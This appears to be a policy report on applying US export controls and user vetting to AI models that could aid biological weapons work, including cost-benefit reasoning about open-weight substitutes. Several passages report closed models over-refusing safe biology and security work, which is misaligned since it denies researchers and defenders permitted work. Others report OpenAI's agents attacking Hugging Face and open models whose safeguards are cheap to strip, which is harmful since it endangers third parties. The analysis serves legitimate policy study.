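Under BIS's definition, a developer who is aware of a "high probability" of a circumstance has knowledge of it, even without being certain. BIS proposed amending the definition in 2004, but the main wording it quoted then was still in force in August 2026.

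The definition gives no percentage for "high probability". NYU Compliance & Enforcement says the standard targets willful blindness and sums it up as "What did you really think was happening?" The main US law against foreign bribery uses the same standard, which helps catch companies that pay bribes through agents.

The case for treating the finding as knowledge is that the developer has documented what its model can do. It can hardly claim to have thought that the model was useless for weapons work. With enough users, it might also be almost certain that one of them would try. Imagine that one subscriber in a million wants to make a biological weapon and that the model has 10 million subscribers. If their intentions are independent, the chance that at least one of them wants to make a weapon is

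1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000 ≈ 99.995%.

The counterargument is that the law applies to a particular transaction, and the chance that any one of these subscribers is an attacker is still one in a million. A more helpful model would not change that chance much unless it attracted vastly more attackers.

The case against requiring a license is much stronger for ordinary subscriptions. If near-certainty that some customer will put a product to a prohibited use counted as knowledge about each sale, a company that sold enough laboratory incubators might need a license for every one. BIS would also have less need for its power to inform exporters of a risk, which CSET describes as a tool for cases where the exporter does not know whether a sale involves a prohibited end use.

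The wording of section 744.6 slightly supports the opposing view, because it requires only that the US person know the service "may assist" the weapons work. An uplift finding is good evidence that a model may assist such work if somebody is doing it. But the developer would still have to know of actual weapons work that its service might assist.

The finding is harder to dismiss when a single transfer serves many people. Suppose the developer sends its model weights to a foreign reseller that will offer the model to 10 million people without checking who they are. This is one export, and the legal question is what will happen to the exported item. With the invented numbers above, at least one of the reseller's customers will almost certainly want to use the model for a weapon. Treating that near-certainty as knowledge would be an aggressive reading of section 744.4, but it would at least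 concern a specific export to a specific company.

An uplift finding also matters more once a developer has some reason to suspect a customer. Suppose would-be attackers are 1,000 times as likely as other users to ask a certain pattern of questions. Someone who asks those questions then has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being an attacker, up from one in a million. That is still a low probability, but CSET explains that BIS's know-your-customer guidance requires an exporter to resolve "red flags" before going ahead. A developer that had measured its model's uplift and then ignored the questions would find it hard to argue that they had seemed unimportant.

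The finding would be more directly relevant if the developer applied for a license, because BIS would then have to decide whether the export would make a material contribution to a weapon. That is close to what an uplift study tries to estimate, if the people in the study resemble the customer.

BIS's red flags for AI depend more on the customer than on what a model can do. In a May 2025 policy statement described by Mondaq, BIS warned suppliers of advanced chips or related services about data centers that train AI models for companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Such training is a sign of possible use for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning does not depend on a biological evaluation of the model.

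The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips continues this approach. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that exporters will have to obtain records of a data center's customer checks, including who owns its customers, to show that they lack knowledge of a prohibited use. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, that is itself a red flag. This is demanding but feasible, because somebody can look up a company's headquarters and owners, unlike a subscriber's plan to make a weapon.

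### Users nobody has identified

CSET argues that the catch-all controls can already deal with some threats from AI. This is largely convincing for state programs and the companies that buy for them. In CSET's example, BIS knows whom to warn because it suspects that a foreign company's customer could use a US-origin model to develop a missile.

The argument assumes that the developer or the government knows who the user is and roughly what they want. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions may have only an email address, a payment card and a location that the user can fake. A developer that posts model weights for anyone to download may not have even that information.

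CSET acknowledges most of this. It says the controls may not apply to purely domestic activity, to cases where nobody knows of a weapons use and BIS has given no warning, or to foreigners abroad using foreign-made items outside US jurisdiction. These gaps leave out many of the people whom novice trials are meant to represent, such as an unknown beginner with a subscription, an American working alone, or a small group abroad that downloads a Chinese model. The catch-alls are therefore well suited to a weapons program that somebody has identified, but they do little about novices, the group that most of the uplift evidence concerns.

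### Vetting users

The practical substitute is for developers to learn more about their users. In 2026, leading AI companies began restricting some of their most capable biology models to organizations they had vetted. Anthropic did this with its Mythos models.

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a separate model for life scientists, in April 2026. To use it, organizations must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict access to approved users (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). At first, only US business customers could use the model. OpenAI opened the preview to eligible organizations worldwide in June (Tarre, *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026) and ended it in September.

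OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two levels of access. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, while Research includes more advanced models and requires a separate review. Approved organizations can use the models only for internal work and can't offer them to outsiders through their own products. If one laboratory at a university has approval, people elsewhere at the university don't get access just by having a university email address.

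OpenAI also offers vetted organizations access to its general models for biological work. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to have a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. The terms cover channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insiders and a named person who oversees access. Customers must report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

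These checks could expose an applicant who invents an employer, and they give OpenAI someone to contact if a problem arises. But much of the application is the organization's own description of its purpose and controls. OpenAI can ask for more documents and cut off access, and a false statement breaches the contract, but OpenAI might still accept a carefully prepared lie. Even an honest application cannot show what each approved employee will do with the answers.

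The most detailed proposal for biological AI models is *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The framework recommends matching the checks on each user to the model's risk and the kind of access the user wants.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
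|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model trained on many kinds of biological sequence, with no experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that designs gene-therapy viruses able to evade existing immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
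| 4, high | A model trained on high-risk pathogens and validated with new experimental data | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to need it |

The checks are looser for a hosted version because the developer can watch for unusual requests and keep its safeguards in place, which it can't do once it has handed over the full model.

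To establish that a user is identifiable and legitimate, a developer would check an email address or phone number and look for a link to a relevant institution or group. If the user must also have a reason for access, the developer might speak to them by video call or check a government-issued ID, then look for publications or other signs that they belong to the scientific community. For a specific project, the developer would examine funding documents or contact someone else at the institution.

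Carter and Butchello list no nationality check, so their checks sort people very differently from export licensing. An American with no scientific affiliation needs no export license but would probably not get a hosted level 3 model. A well-published virologist in Iran might pass the same checks, even though a US developer could need a license to send her controlled technology. Vetting can therefore cover domestic novices, whom export law misses, but it does not replace a license for foreign users.

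It would not exclude every novice, either. Most participants in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues were undergraduates, and many presumably had university email addresses. They might have passed the basic check, which could give them the full version of a level 2 model or a hosted version of a level 3 model. Requiring publications or a real project would stop more of them, but it would also exclude some students with good reasons to use the model.

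Carter and Butchello recognize that tests of legitimacy tend to favor researchers at wealthy, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. They recommend flexible criteria, and one expert they interviewed wanted a person, not an automated system, to assess applications. This seems fairer, but it takes time and money, and small developers with high staff turnover may struggle to maintain even simple checks. Carter and Butchello accept that the decision rests on good-faith judgment, however carefully a developer checks applicants.

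Companies that make DNA to order often ask for signed approval from the customer's institutional biosafety officer when a sequence resembles part of a pathogen or toxin. The framework does not ask for this even at level 4, which is understandable because a model provides only designs and predictions, while these companies ship physical material. But signed approval might also suit the few models at level 4, since it would involve someone who knows both the applicant and the laboratory.

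Vetting also affects what a developer knows for legal purposes. A developer that asks customers about their research and monitors their requests may learn facts that trigger a license requirement. A company that sells anonymous subscriptions is less likely to learn them. It can't deliberately ignore warning signs, but failing to ask millions of ordinary customers about their plans probably wouldn't count as willful avoidance. The catch-all controls therefore give a developer little reason to start vetting, though one that does vet has a strong reason to act on what it finds.

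A state weapons program would be the hardest user to detect this way. It could apply through a real institute, with published scientists, genuine identity documents and a plausible vaccine project. A developer would have little chance of finding the hidden purpose, but an intelligence agency might already know about it. BIS could then tell the developer that it needs a license to serve that institute. Because the developer had vetted its customers, it would know which accounts to close.

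## What wrong inclusions and omissions cost

Any licensing rule will restrict some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. How many of each mistake a government should accept depends on how much harm a restriction would prevent, which depends heavily on what a refused customer can get elsewhere.

### Forty models and one test

Suppose BIS screens 40 AI models, of which 4 add serious danger. Its test catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. On average, the test will:

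- flag 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 dangerous models;
- flag 36 × 0.2 = 7.2 harmless models;
- miss 0.4 dangerous models.

Of the 10.8 flagged models, 3.6 are dangerous, so a flagged model has a one-in-three chance of being dangerous. Most flags are false alarms, even though the test catches 90% of dangerous models, because there are nine harmless models for every dangerous one. A model that passes still has about a 1.4% chance of being dangerous (0.4 ÷ 29.2).

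To decide whether a one-in-three chance justifies a license requirement, BIS could control a model when

p × a × H > C

Here p is the chance that the model is dangerous, H is the expected harm if a dangerous model reaches users without restrictions, a is the share of that harm the control prevents, and C is the burden the control imposes. BIS must count C whether or not the model is dangerous, because legitimate users still lose access or wait for a license.

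Suppose H is 20 times C and p is one third. If the control prevents all the harm (a = 1), its expected benefit is about 6.7 times its cost, so it is worthwhile. If it prevents only a tenth of the harm (a = 0.1), the expected benefit is about 0.67 times the cost, and BIS should not control the model. The control breaks even at a = 0.15.

The table shows how likely a model must be to be dangerous before control is worthwhile, which is C ÷ (a × H).

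| Harm compared with cost | Control prevents all of it | Control prevents a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| H = 5C | More than 20% | Never worthwhile |
| H = 20C | More than 5% | More than 50% |
| H = 1,000C | More than 0.1% | More than 1% |

These numbers are illustrative, and H is the least known of them. It depends on how many people would attempt an attack, how much the model would help them and how many people an attack would kill. License delays and lost sales give a partial idea of C, but nobody has observed a pandemic caused with the help of AI.

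### When the same help is available elsewhere

Foreign availability means that a comparable item exists outside the control's reach. It lowers *a* in the decision rule. If BIS keeps a model from 100 would-be attackers and 90 of them find an equally helpful one elsewhere, the control prevents about a tenth of the harm.

The quality of the substitute matters as much as the number of people who switch. If the other model gives only 60% as much help, the control removes all the help from 10 people and 40% of it from the other 90. Then *a* = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46, and the control is worth about three times its cost.

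A dangerous model that BIS misses can also substitute for one it controls. Suppose the four dangerous models are equally helpful, so an attacker needs only one. If the test's errors are independent, then when it catches one model, the chance that it also catches the other three is 0.9³, or about 73%. With 20 dangerous models, the chance of catching the other 19 would be about 14%. Controlling models one by one therefore becomes less useful as dangerous models become more common, even if the test stays equally accurate.

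Developers already justify releasing models by pointing to the availability of similar ones. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes tests of a programming model for chemical and biological risks. The model consistently performed at or below the level of similar open models, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Alibaba. Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add to the risk of a catastrophe.

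A developer can sensibly argue that its model adds little to what others have already released. But once one developer has released a dangerous model, every later developer of a similar model can accurately say the same. The first release therefore deserves much more scrutiny than later ones.

### Weights that anyone can download

Under the published exclusion, a foreign laboratory needs no license to download weights that are open to everyone. But not every model called "open" clearly qualifies. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under the MIT license, which lets anyone copy and share it. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025) notes that other developers forbid commercial use. That restriction probably would not matter, since the exclusion depends on whether people can freely obtain and share the material. A ban on sharing the weights might matter,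 and so might a download page that admits only approved biologists. A developer that vets its users could then need a license for a transfer that would need none if it posted the weights for everyone.

The AI Diffusion Rule reached some closed weights trained abroad on chips made with US technology, but even it exempted open weights, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains. BIS could narrow the exclusion for future models, as it did for certain firearm files. But it could not recall the copies people already have, and it would find it very hard to stop a company in Beijing from posting new ones.

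### How far open models trail closed ones

The latest figures come from Sebastian Raschka, a language-model engineer who compares models on a fixed version of a general performance index. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese news summary, he found that leading open-weight models were mostly two to six months behind closed ones at release. On its release day, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. By December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, with a score of 337, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368.

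Measuring the gap on release day somewhat understates how far open models lag, because closed models keep improving until the next open release. Still, other methods give similar figures. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open models, estimated the gap at 4.4 months in September. The research group Epoch AI puts it at four months.

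*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the model's overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and its cyber capabilities to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was only about four months older. The National Law Review mistakenly gives Opus 4.6 as the overall comparison, which shows how easily a finding about one capability can be misreported as a finding about others.

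If a model is only a few months ahead of open models, a control can prevent less harm, but this is a better argument for a short control than for none. Suppose a dangerous model would be useful to attackers for two years, with the harm spread evenly, and an equally good open model appears after four months. Even a perfect control would prevent only a sixth of the harm. In the example, that is worth about 1.1 times the cost of a two-year control. If BIS lifted the control after four months, it would avoid most of that cost and lose almost none of the benefit.

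Running the best open models is also harder than downloading them. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla lists a setup of 64 or more specialized chips for serving it. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top score on the index Mozilla used. A government program could manage the hardware, but a beginner at home would need a smaller model or a hosted copy. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* notes that almost any cloud provider can sell access to an open-weight model, so hosted copies are easy to find.

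### What biological tests of open models show

None of these gaps shows how far behind a model is in biology. A model that is four months behind in programming can be much further behind in virology, or not behind at all, depending on its training data and how its developer adjusted it afterward.

Government evaluations of Chinese models in 2026 provide little direct evidence about biological uplift. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on cyber tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also covers hacking. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, and the model answered more of them, in more detail, than the US models CAISI tested. But CAISI didn't measure whether the answers were accurate, so a model could do badly on this safeguard test by confidently giving wrong instructions, which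 might not help an attacker.

RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) gives more direct evidence. In it, Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, describes a biosecurity study of several open-weight models. Her team found that these models had capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models and safeguards that were trivial and cheap to remove. She adds that getting information from a model is one small step toward an attack, because the attacker would still have to obtain materials and then make, test and release the agent.

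The nonprofit SaferAI also tested GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model was a few months behind the frontier on cyber and biology tasks and refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. This is one organization's result for one model, but it agrees with RAND's.

The gap between open-weight and closed models is easier to see in ordinary biomedical research. *BioStudyBench* (2026) tested eight models on 25 tasks based on recent studies. With data and software tools, the four open-weight models averaged a 70% pass rate and the four closed models 89%. Without them, the averages were 26% and 40%. The best open model, GLM 5.3, beat one of the closed models. These scores do not show how much either group of models would help an attacker, because analyzing medical data differs from working with pathogens.

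Refusals can distort such comparisons, because a closed model that refuses a question may get the same zero as an open model that does not know the answer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* therefore also gives accuracy on only the questions a model answered, for one of its biology tests. An official who wants to know what an open model adds needs that figure, because users can remove the open model's refusals.

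The evidence suggests that *a* is fairly low for hosted access to a language model once good open models have caught up, but nobody has quantified it. The evidence is much less informative about biological AI models, for which a substitute would have to perform the same specialized task.

### Costs of controlling too much

The June 2026 order against Anthropic cut off allies and ordinary subscribers along with any possible attacker. President Macron of France warned at the G7 summit that a US ability to "turn off the switch" overnight would damage both the economies that build on American AI and the American companies, according to the National Law Review.

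Some customers may already have reacted to the order. Hindustan Times reports that customers of OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, used leading American and Chinese models about equally in May 2026. In June, use of the American models rose by two thirds, while use of the Chinese models tripled. The article attributes the adoption of Chinese models partly to unpredictable US decisions on access. But Chinese models were also much cheaper, and one of them, GLM-5.2, came out in June, so the order may explain only a small part of the change.

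Figures for lost medical research are harder to find. Accounts of the shutdown describe foreign partners and customers who lost access, but they do not estimate how many experiments stopped or how long a drug might be delayed. Such a delay would also be hard to trace to the control, so C is easy to underestimate.

Rivera says that controlling access would also burden the people who make biological AI models. Academic groups build many of these models, which have already sped up the design of antibodies and antivenoms. To control access, a group would have to host its model and check its users, which Rivera says would be prohibitively expensive for academics. Other researchers would also find it harder to improve the model. He gives no budget figures, but his claim about expense is plausible for a laboratory that can train a model for $10,000 and has no staff to run a service.

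Developers' own filters provide better numbers. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 and compared the results with those of earlier models, including Claude Opus 4, which had refused to answer more than half the questions in a test on molecular biology methods that experts consider essential for any laboratory in the field. Export law did not require those refusals, but if a license depends on how well a model's filters work, its developer has a reason to block more questions of this kind.

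Overblocking on that scale does not seem typical now. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of 52 models with 542 questions written by experts, including 144 harmless ones that models should always answer. Most models answered nearly all of the harmless ones, and the strictest answered 75%, refusing about 36. The wrong refusals mostly concerned topics close to dangerous ones. Google also increased Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous questions by almost 30% without making it refuse more harmless ones.

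Another 149 questions concern dual-use research that SecureBio thinks models should discuss with verified researchers but not with the public. A filter that treats all users alike must either refuse the researchers or answer the public. *BioTIER* (2026), the paper describing the test, says there is little guidance on how to give verified researchers such access.

The clearest case of controls weakening defense comes from computer security. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate because their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. *CyberDualEval* (2026) suggests the problem is more widespread. Five of the seven closed models in the study refused every unsafe request, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. Vaccine researchers could face the same problem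 in an outbreak, although SecureBio's figures for biology are much better.

### Costs of controlling too little

BIS can lift a control it places on a harmless model by mistake, as Commerce lifted one after 18 days in June, but nobody can recall the copies once a developer mistakenly releases dangerous weights. Rivera says there is no effective way to monitor or control a model after an open release, because anyone can modify a copy and run it privately.

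Safeguards on a closed model at least give its developer a chance to notice misuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that in 2026 Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic banned and reported accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. If those people had run an open-weight model on their own computers, the model's developer would probably never have known.

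Open models also usually start with weaker safeguards. In SecureBio's test, the most cautious closed models refused almost all of the dangerous questions, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Many developers also release open models without testing for the risks that come with open weights. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models from 2025 and early 2026. Developers followed all four of the paper's recommended evaluation practices for only one family, and none of the four for most families.

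Developers have fewer ways to safeguard biological AI models, because a protein model does not hold conversations in which it could refuse a request. They mainly leave data about dangerous organisms out of the training set. The effectiveness of such measures was unclear, so Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) built a set of tests for it in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. Someone who has the weights and the missing data may be able to train the model on that data.

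Guerra worries more about open biological tools and data, including those from universities, than about drug companies' proprietary ones. She told Axios in August 2026 that most of the dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed. If she is right, governments still have time to decide how to handle the most dangerous biological models before anyone publishes them. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes RAND's preferred approach as several layers of protection that reinforce one another, so that a failure in one need not lead to an attack.

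### How many false alarms to accept

People who would accept many false alarms usually think H is enormous. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who worries that many malicious people lack only the skill to kill on a large scale. If AI gives them an easy way to kill millions, he writes, "sooner or later one of them will do it". Goldsmith, writing for the Pacific Forum, compares the possible consequences to those of a nuclear war.

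If H is 1,000 times C, the decision rule recommends control for any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous, even when control prevents only a tenth of the harm. The 29.2 models that pass the test each have a 1.4% chance of being dangerous, so BIS should control all 40 models regardless of their test results. Someone who thinks H is this large but still wants to rely on testing needs a much more accurate test, or a reason to think H is smaller.

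One argument for the opposing view is that biological attacks are rare. David Manheim, a biosecurity researcher, points out in Transformer that most people do not want to commit terrorism, and those who do rarely have the necessary expertise and resources. Many developers of biological models also argue that a design on a computer is harmless until somebody makes it, which gives DNA suppliers a chance to stop an attack. Rivera accepts this argument for current models but warns that better designs will need less laboratory testing.

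Others object to broad controls even if H is large, because they think a is small. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter against banning open-weight models. They acknowledged that the models carry real risks but argued that defenders need tools as capable as the attackers'. Many of the signatories sell or use open models, but that does not make their argument wrong. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, makes a similar argument from his company's experience. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos answers that attackers adapt faster than defenders, and that a hospital cannot change its systems in a week as a criminal group can.

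A control could make *a* negative. Suppose an attacker uses a hosted model whose developer monitors for suspicious requests. If BIS cuts him off and he moves to an equally good open model, he gets the same help, but the developer can no longer report him. In that case, a larger *H* makes the control worse. Anyone who wants broad controls because a pandemic would be irreversible therefore also has to show that refused users would not switch to another model.

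Even a one-in-three chance that a model is dangerous may justify keeping its weights closed if they are unpublished and no substitute for the model exists yet, because a mistaken release would be permanent. The same chance is a much weaker reason to cut off hosted access to a model when people can already download one that is just as good at the relevant biology.

Foreign governments can change this balance. The National Law Review puts the US and Chinese share of the computing power used for frontier AI at about 90%, so restrictions in both countries would leave few new substitutes. Goldsmith argues that both countries have an interest in managing the biological risks of open models together. China's position is not settled. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that in a July 2026 speech President Xi both encouraged open-source AI and called for laws, monitoring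 and early-warning systems to keep the technology secure. If China stopped its companies from publishing their most capable biology models, a US control on similar models would prevent more harm, although people could still use older weights they had already downloaded.

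## Who decides, on what evidence and how fast

The number of mistakes BIS makes depends on its procedure as well as its tests. Someone is more likely to catch an error in a biological evaluation if several agencies and the public can examine the evidence, but this review takes time, and developers keep releasing models in the meantime. Under US law, BIS can create a new control through either a slow, public process or a fast, private one.

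### The ordinary route

Congress set out the slow route in ECRA (50 U.S.C. § 4817). The Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, with other agencies where appropriate, identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and how well a control would limit its spread abroad. They must also invite public comment.

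The Commerce Department then imposes the control, which must normally include a license requirement for countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. The State Department must also propose that the relevant multilateral group, which for biology is the Australia Group, control the technology.

Congress wrote ECRA broadly enough to allow uplift studies, though it did not mention them. Under the act's statement of policy, agencies should draw on expertise from industry and academia to identify technologies. 50 U.S.C. § 4817 allows both public and classified information as evidence.

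| Step | What an uplift study could add | Who could contest it |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Evidence that a type of model helps people do dangerous work | Other agencies and the government's advisory committees |
| Statutory factors | A comparison with foreign or open models, to show how much a control would prevent | Other agencies and the advisory committees |
| Public comment | New results, or criticism of the results behind the proposal | Anyone, but only if BIS has published the evidence |
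| Level of control | Evidence of which users gain most, since Commerce must consider end uses and end users | Other agencies |
| Proposal to the Australia Group | Evidence that might persuade other governments | Any member |

Public comment is the best opportunity for outsiders to challenge the evidence. If BIS relied on the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, a developer could point to the inconclusive laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. A biosecurity group could reply that the trial used models from mid-2025. But if BIS relied on a classified test, outsiders couldn't check it. At least half the members of Commerce's advisory committee on emerging technology are supposed to have security clearances, so those members could examine such a test on the public's behalf.

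Outsiders have much less chance to contest the evidence after BIS adopts a control. Congress exempted most of BIS's work under ECRA from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on rulemaking and court review (U.S. Code, 2019). Companies usually rely on that act to ask a court to overturn an agency's decision as unreasonable, so a developer who thinks BIS misread a study can't bring the usual challenge.

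The developer can still argue that BIS went beyond its powers, as Legion LegalTech did in June, but a court could decide such a claim without examining the technical evidence.

Commerce also may not use section 4817 to control anything covered by certain exceptions in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, including the one for informational materials. Legion's argument that Fable 5's answers are informational materials might therefore apply to an order under section 4817 as well as to sanctions.

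### Eleven months for one type of software

ECCN 2D352, the entry for software that runs DNA synthesizers, shows how long the ordinary route can take. The agencies had found that someone could use this software with a listed machine to make pathogens and toxins without acquiring controlled genetic material. The rest of the timetable is in the Federal Register:

- On November 6, 2020, BIS published a proposed rule and asked for comments.
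- In May 2021, the Australia Group agreed to the control at a virtual meeting. Members later adopted it under a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless a member objects by a set date.
- On October 5, 2021, the US rule took effect, 333 days after the proposal.

Shipments already on their way to a port on October 5 could still be exported under the old rules if they left the country before December 6.

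This was a fairly easy case, because the software worked with listed machines and BIS expected few license applications. Only four people or organizations commented. One worried about research with allies, and BIS answered that exports to Australia Group countries would generally need no license. Another claimed the ITAR already covered the software, but BIS disagreed. None of the comments BIS summarized disputed what the software could do.

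That would probably be the main dispute with an AI model, so 11 months looks closer to a minimum than an average. That figure also excludes the time the agencies spent identifying the software before November 2020, when ECRA had already been law for more than two years.

If BIS had proposed a control on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, when Anthropic published the model's system card, a rule moving at the same pace would take effect in March 2027. By late November 2026, Anthropic had followed that model with Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. If open models trail closed ones by about four months in biology, as they seem to in general performance, a comparable open model would have been available for about seven months before the rule took effect.

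The ordinary route is still useful, because a rule that describes a function, as 2D352 does, can apply to products that did not exist when BIS wrote it. Eleven months is reasonable for deciding what kind of biological capability should require a license, but far too long for deciding whether a particular model has that capability. BIS could set the criterion once through the ordinary route and use a faster procedure to apply it to each model.

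### What a letter leaves out

An is-informed letter takes effect as soon as the company receives it. The law firm HSF Kramer says Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with the June order. BIS does not have to publish such a letter or ask for comments. The public learned the wording of the June letter only because Bloomberg obtained it.

Congress expected BIS to use letters in this area. Section 4817 gives "informing a person that a license is required" as an example of an interim control. However, it authorizes these controls for technology that the agencies have identified through a process that includes public comment. Congress did not specify that the comments must come before the letter, so Commerce could argue that it may act first and ask for comments later. That seems a fair reading if Commerce does later ask for them, but it withdrew the June order without doing so.

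A letter probably avoids another check. ECRA requires the President to notify two congressional committees of proposed amendments to the EAR and explain the reasons for them, but a letter to one company doesn't amend the regulations.

HSF Kramer says BIS's growing use of these letters, including one to the chipmaker Nvidia in 2025, makes the rules more volatile. A quick reversal is welcome when new evidence clears a model. But a company that receives a letter has no right to see the evidence behind it, so it may not know what would get the letter withdrawn.

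### Agreement in the Australia Group

Congress calls multilateral export controls the "most effective" kind in ECRA's statement of policy. When other suppliers apply the same control, a refused customer has fewer alternatives. But the Australia Group decides by consensus, so any member can block a new entry on its common lists.

*The Australia Group at 40*, by Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) researcher Brockmann (2025), explains how the group works. The full membership meets once a year, usually in Paris, and members usually hold one other meeting in between. Licensing and policy officials agree on most changes to the lists, while technical experts discuss new technologies in a separate group. Members can also adopt a change between meetings through the silence procedure.

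Outside critics say the group is slow to control emerging technologies because it meets at most twice a year, needs consensus and lacks high-level political support. Brockmann thinks the technologies are also part of the problem, because it is hard to write an entry while the technical features that might define it are still changing. Governments may also disagree about the risk, or worry about losing business if they act too early. Biological AI has all of these problems, and governments are unlikely to agree on a test score when the companies that build the models haven't agreed on a threshold.

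Many members prefer to rely on catch-all controls and on advice to companies and researchers until a technology stops changing quickly. This is sensible for exports to a laboratory that raises suspicion, but it does little about anonymous users of a chatbot.

Still, the Australia Group is probably the best forum available. Brockmann notes that it is the only multilateral export-control group without Russia and has been the most consistent at agreeing changes to its lists. For 2D352, it agreed to a control within about six months of the US proposal.

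The Australia Group held its 2026 annual meeting in Paris from June 8 to 12, and Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic on the last day. The chair's statement reports that members discussed AI and "noted both its benefits and risks" (Australia Group, 2026). It also reports updates to the common lists but does not mention an entry for AI models. Members may have gone further in private, since most of the group's detailed work is confidential.

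Even if the group added certain biological models to its lists, Britain could still approve a customer that the United States had refused. The next annual meeting will be in Paris in mid-2027, after a smaller one in Bratislava.

The United States can act alone in the meantime. If the State Department proposes a control and the group has not adopted it after three years, the responsible US agency may decide whether national security justifies keeping the US control. Three years is a long time in AI development, so a unilateral control on models would need a much earlier review.

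### Who can supply the evidence

Developers have the most evidence about their own models, including test results from versions without safeguards, but they have the most to lose from an export control. Outside evaluators such as SecureBio have biological expertise and less at stake, but they need the developer's cooperation to test a closed model before release. Academic trials can help check the findings of both groups, though they usually appear after newer models have replaced the ones tested.

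Government evaluators can be independent of the developer and still get early access to its models. In the United States, this is mainly the job of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations and has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Martijn Rasser is a vice president at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US organization that works on technology and national security.

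CAISI had only about 30 staff in July 2026 and had received about $30 million in total since 2024. Rasser says this is about a tenth of what its British counterpart, AISI, spends. A team of that size can test a new model's answers to virology questions and its safeguards, but it could hardly run a large laboratory trial for every major release.

CAISI is also not independent of the department that imposes the controls. Its leaders serve at the pleasure of the Commerce Secretary, who signed the June letters. If BIS restricted a model because of a CAISI evaluation, the tester and the decision-maker would both answer to him. (The center also has a new name. In October 2026, ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* called it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.)

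AISI doesn't report to Commerce and could have checked the reported bypass, but the June order cut off its access to Fable 5 along with that of other foreign users. A future order would be easier to check if it exempted named government testers from the start.

### The June 2026 executive order

On June 2, 2026, ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It requires agencies to develop a classified way to measure how good AI models are at hacking and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

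The agencies also have to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a May draft allowed up to 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14.

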